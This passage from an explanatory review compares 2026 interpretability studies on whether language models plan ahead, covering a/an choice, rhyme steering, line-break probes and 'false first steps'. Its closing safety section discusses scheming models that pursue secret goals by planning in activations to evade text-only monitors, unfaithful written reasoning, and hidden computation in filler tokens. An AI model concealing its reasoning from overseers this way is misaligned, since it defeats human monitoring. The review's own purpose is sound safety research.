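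Smaller models sometimes failed even when they could work out the later word. In another task, a model read that there were 5 dogs and 4 went away, and had to continue "Now there". Models below 14 billion parameters could work out that one dog remained but didn't use that number to choose the verb, so they wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

Hanna and Ameisen then looked for features that represented the later word before the model wrote the article. Setting these features to zero made the model less likely to write "an" where it was correct. Multiplying them by five in sentences where the model had failed made "an" much more likely, while boosting random features didn't help. These changes had almost no effect when the correct article was "a", probably because a model can write "a" by default.

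The "accountant" feature seems to promote "an" largely through other features that promote the right article, rather than directly as a learned association. When the researchers boosted it while preventing it from influencing any other feature, the effect was much weaker. Alternatively, "an accountant" might behave like a single long word, but that is less plausible for "is 1", where they found similar features.

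The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models had parts of the same mechanism. When they failed on "an", far fewer planning features were active than when they succeeded. This suggests that the ability develops gradually and that smaller models have it before they can use it reliably.

Maar and colleagues also studied the choice between "a" and "an", in 23 models from four families with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They asked the models questions whose answers were nouns such as "eye" or "heart". At the question mark, they added a pattern to the model's activations to push it from one noun towards the other. In every model, the push changed the answers and shifted the balance between "a" and "an" towards the article that fits the new noun.

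That result is compatible with the failures of the smallest Qwen-3 models. Pushing a model towards "heart" can make it write "a" somewhat more often, even if it often chooses the wrong article without the push. Maar and colleagues measured whether the later noun could influence the article. Hanna and Ameisen also required the influence to be strong enough for the model to choose the correct article without intervention.

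### Do the words before a rhyme prepare for it?

For rhymes, Maar and colleagues used ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ight" or "-ing". They calculated a steering vector, a pattern that they could add to the activations to move a model from one family to another:

steering vector = 1.5 × (average activations for "-ight" lines − average activations for "-ing" lines)

They added this vector at only one token, near the end of the first line. In one couplet the first line ended with "wing", and Gemma2 9B normally continued "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With the vector added, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In most models, steered lines ended with the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines rhymed correctly. Steering worked less well in a few models that were poor at rhyming.

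To test whether the words before the rhyme led up to it, the researchers deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had a model supply the next word. For example, a line that originally ended in "trick" became "And stood for years, enduring every". Suppose the model now gives an "-ick" word 20 times in 100, but a word from each of the other rhyme families only 3 times in 100 on average. The remaining words must favour "-ick", since the first line, which set the rhyme, is gone.

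All 23 models scored above chance on this regeneration measure. Lines written under steering favoured the new rhyme about as much as ordinary lines favoured the original one. Maar and colleagues conclude that even models with 1 billion parameters choose earlier words to suit a rhyme.

The result for ordinary lines could partly reflect their topic. After a line about a bird's wing, a model may write about soaring and joy, which makes "sing" a likely ending even if the model didn't plan it. Steering provides stronger evidence because the first line stays the same. But lines ending in "light" and "night" may also share some meaning, which could remain in the vector after averaging.

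Hanna and Ameisen found much less preparation in couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model they tested produced exact rhymes about 60% of the time. When they suppressed the original rhyme sound at the end of the first line and boosted another, the larger models used the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The middle of the second line changed too, but with the boost still in place, the models were just as likely to produce the new rhyme after the original middle words as after the changed ones, so the changes didn't make the new rhyme easier to reach.

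This test could have missed a small amount of preparation because the boosted sound was still available when the model chose the last word of the line. The model could therefore find the new rhyme whatever the middle of the line contained. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and any steering before regenerating the last word, so the model had to rely on the words just before it.

The two groups' accounts of how the models rhyme are more alike than their conclusions. In Qwen-3, Hanna and Ameisen found that features signalling the approaching end of the line make the model retrieve the rhyme sound from earlier text. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced most of the steering effect in four couplets to two attention heads, units that bring information from earlier positions. These heads drew information from the end of the first line and mainly affected the words near the end of the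 second.

Both accounts suggest that a model can keep track of a rhyme sound through most of a line but prepare only the last few words. Hanna and Ameisen also found occasional features that promoted a specific word slightly early, such as one that promoted "night" before the model wrote "in the night". When they boosted such features in short stories, larger models sometimes wrote a whole phrase to fit the word. Speakers seem to choose a word before preparing its sound. The models seem to have the sound first, but this may be because a rhyme fixes the sound in advance.

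### The last word or the line break

Ma and Rui asked where in the text a model keeps the information about its rhyme. The model could retrieve the sound from the last word of the first line whenever it needs a rhyme, or it could first copy the sound to the line break and use it from there.

The distinction matters because an unchanged last word already gives the model the sound to rhyme with. In one test, Ma and Rui took a line ending in "fright" and replaced the activations for that word with those for "fear". The model continued "and hoped that someone would appear". A model that doesn't plan could produce the same rhyme by using the replaced activations only when it reaches the end of the second line.

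They tested both positions in 14 models, changing all the layers at once. These are some of the rates at which the models switched to the new rhyme:

| Model | Changing the last word | Changing the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
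| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied much on the line break. When the researchers changed one layer at a time, the rhyme depended on the last word in the early layers and on the line break from around layer 30 of 62. Just five attention heads carried most of the information from the last word to the line break. Changing only what those heads copied from the last word redirected the rhyme 57% of the time, nearly as often as replacing everything at the line break in the best layer (63%).

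In couplets, probes found unused information about the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models. The rhyme was about eight tokens away on average, and the probes did much better than probes looking eight tokens ahead in ordinary passages, which did no better than guessing from how common each token was. The models may get this information just by looking back at the last word of the line.

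Ma and Rui counted how often the final rhyme changed. Even for Gemma-3-27B, this doesn't show that the model chose its middle words to prepare for the rhyme. A model could move information about the rhyme sound to the line break but not use it until it writes the rhyming word.

### What each study counts as planning

The 2026 results seem to conflict. Maar and colleagues find planning in models with as few as 1 billion parameters, while Hanna and Ameisen find that it emerges as models grow. Ma and Rui find that a probe can read information about rhymes at places in the model where most models don't use it. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each group counts as planning and where it looks.

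| Study | What counts as evidence of planning | Where the researchers looked or intervened |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Work that helps later tokens at the expense of the present one | All positions, during training |
| Nainani and colleagues | A feature for a later word also affects the next word and the words between | Positions before the next word |
| Hanna and Ameisen | A represented later word causes both that word and earlier words that prepare for it | Just before an article, or at the end of a line |
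| Maar and colleagues | A changed representation leads to a new later word, and the words between make it more likely | The last word, line break or question mark |
| Ma and Rui | Changed activations redirect the later rhyme | The last word and line break, separately |

Most of the apparent conflict between Maar and colleagues and Ma and Rui disappears when their results are compared at the same position in the text. Both groups could redirect rhymes at the last word in a wide range of models, and both found that the line break mattered in Gemma-3-27B but not in the Qwen3 or Llama models. Maar and colleagues also found an effect at the line break in Gemma2 9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test.

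By themselves, Maar and colleagues' last-word results are weak evidence of planning. The best results usually came from changing activations in the lower layers, where the model has done little with the word it has just read, so the change is a lot like showing it a different word. The regeneration measure matters more because it tests whether the rest of the line changes to suit the new rhyme.

Hanna and Ameisen may have found so little preparation for rhymes because their test is less sensitive. The regeneration measure can detect a slight preference for a rhyme, whereas their test may need the preparation to be strong enough to add to an already boosted sound. Where they intervened can't explain the difference in results, since they also did so at the end of the first line. Model family can't fully explain it either, since both groups tested Qwen3 models. Running both tests on the same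 lines would show whether sensitivity accounts for the difference.

Nainani and colleagues found no planning in the carrot couplet, but that result comes from one couplet and one small model. Their test also checks for a particular later word. A model that had selected a rhyme sound but not yet the word "habit" could fail that test and still score above chance on the regeneration measure.

Pre-caching differs from the planning in Hanna and Ameisen's article test because, in that test, representing "accountant" helps the model choose the present token, "an". A model could do either without the other, although both abilities seem to increase with model size.

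None of these definitions requires a model to compare several later words and choose an earlier word because of what it would lead to. The features for "rabbit" and "habit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku come closest to showing this, but features for two possible endings can be active without the model comparing them.

### False first steps

A model's plan might also change while it writes. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, offer this as an explanation for why probes usually find information about only the next few tokens. They start from this equation:

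P(next token) = sum over possible continuations of P(next token | continuation) × P(continuation | text so far)

It generalizes the earlier calculation for "an", which added the probabilities for "accountant" and "bookkeeper". In their account, a model's predictions are uncertain right after a prompt that a person wrote, because human text differs from the model's own. As the model adds its own text, its predictions become more certain and its plan changes less. An early plan would then predict later tokens poorly because the model had since changed it.

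The equation holds for any consistent set of probabilities, so it doesn't show that a model computes the sum or represents the continuations. Yan and colleagues therefore ran two experiments on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

In one experiment, the models produced a series of 60 guesses at the heights of random British adults for each of 69 starting heights. The researchers used the activations after each guess to predict the guess three places later. These predictions improved over the series until they explained nearly 80% of the variation in the guesses for Llama and almost all of it for Qwen.

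The improvement may not reflect planning. The researchers asked for independent guesses, but if a model instead settled into a regular pattern, such as 0, 2, 4, 6, its later numbers would become easy to predict without any plan. Yan and colleagues didn't test whether changing activations would change the later numbers.

In the other experiment, the models saw 64 numbers drawn at random around a fixed average and had to continue the series. The researchers then showed each model only its own 64 numbers and had it continue again. If unfamiliar text causes poor first steps, the first number should be closer to the true average the second time. Llama's first numbers, averaged over 100 attempts, were:

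| True average | After the random numbers | After Llama's own numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 43.7 | 49.2 |
| 30 | 29.4 | 33.7 |
| 10 | −1.9 | 9.4 |
| 0 | −9.6 | −2.7 |
| −10 | −14.5 | −14.3 |
| −30 | −31.8 | −34.3 |
| −50 | −47.7 | −49.8 |

Llama's own numbers helped a lot when the true average was 50, 10 or 0, but its first number was further off when the average was 30 or −30. For Qwen, none of the seven differences was statistically reliable. A bad first number can also come from a poor estimate of the average, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the model had a plan and later corrected it. These experiments don't establish that plans shift during an answer, but the idea is worth testing.

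### Why hidden plans matter for safety

If a model plans internally instead of writing its plan down before it acts, there is no text to check. Hanna and Ameisen are concerned about scheming, in which a model works towards a secret goal. In earlier experiments, researchers induced models to scheme and caught them by reading their written reasoning. A model that could do the same planning in its activations might go undetected by anyone who monitored only its text. Nainani and colleagues likewise warn that hidden planning could help a model pursue unintended goals or conceal its reasoning.

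A model may also settle on an answer before it writes the reasoning for it. Maar and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues biased models towards wrong answers, and the models often wrote explanations that justified those answers. Maar and colleagues see this as a form of internal planning, since the answer shapes the steps that are supposed to lead to it.

The planning found so far is much simpler than scheming. It involves a rhyme, a grammatical article or a short piece of code, and Hanna and Ameisen report little complex planning in Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. They still recommend monitoring planning because it seems to increase with model size. This will be difficult because few researchers outside the AI companies have the tools to trace features in large models.

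Wu and colleagues instead suggest myopic training, which might produce models whose computation at each position serves only to predict the next token. Such models may be easier to understand. Myopic training might also prevent models from doing hidden work while they process filler tokens, meaningless symbols that can give a model extra room to compute.

Nobody has yet shown that myopic models are easier to interpret, and the growing myopia gap suggests that larger models would lose more accuracy from myopic training. Such training also wouldn't remove all look-ahead. A myopic model could still learn to represent "accountant" before writing "an", because doing so helps it predict the next token.
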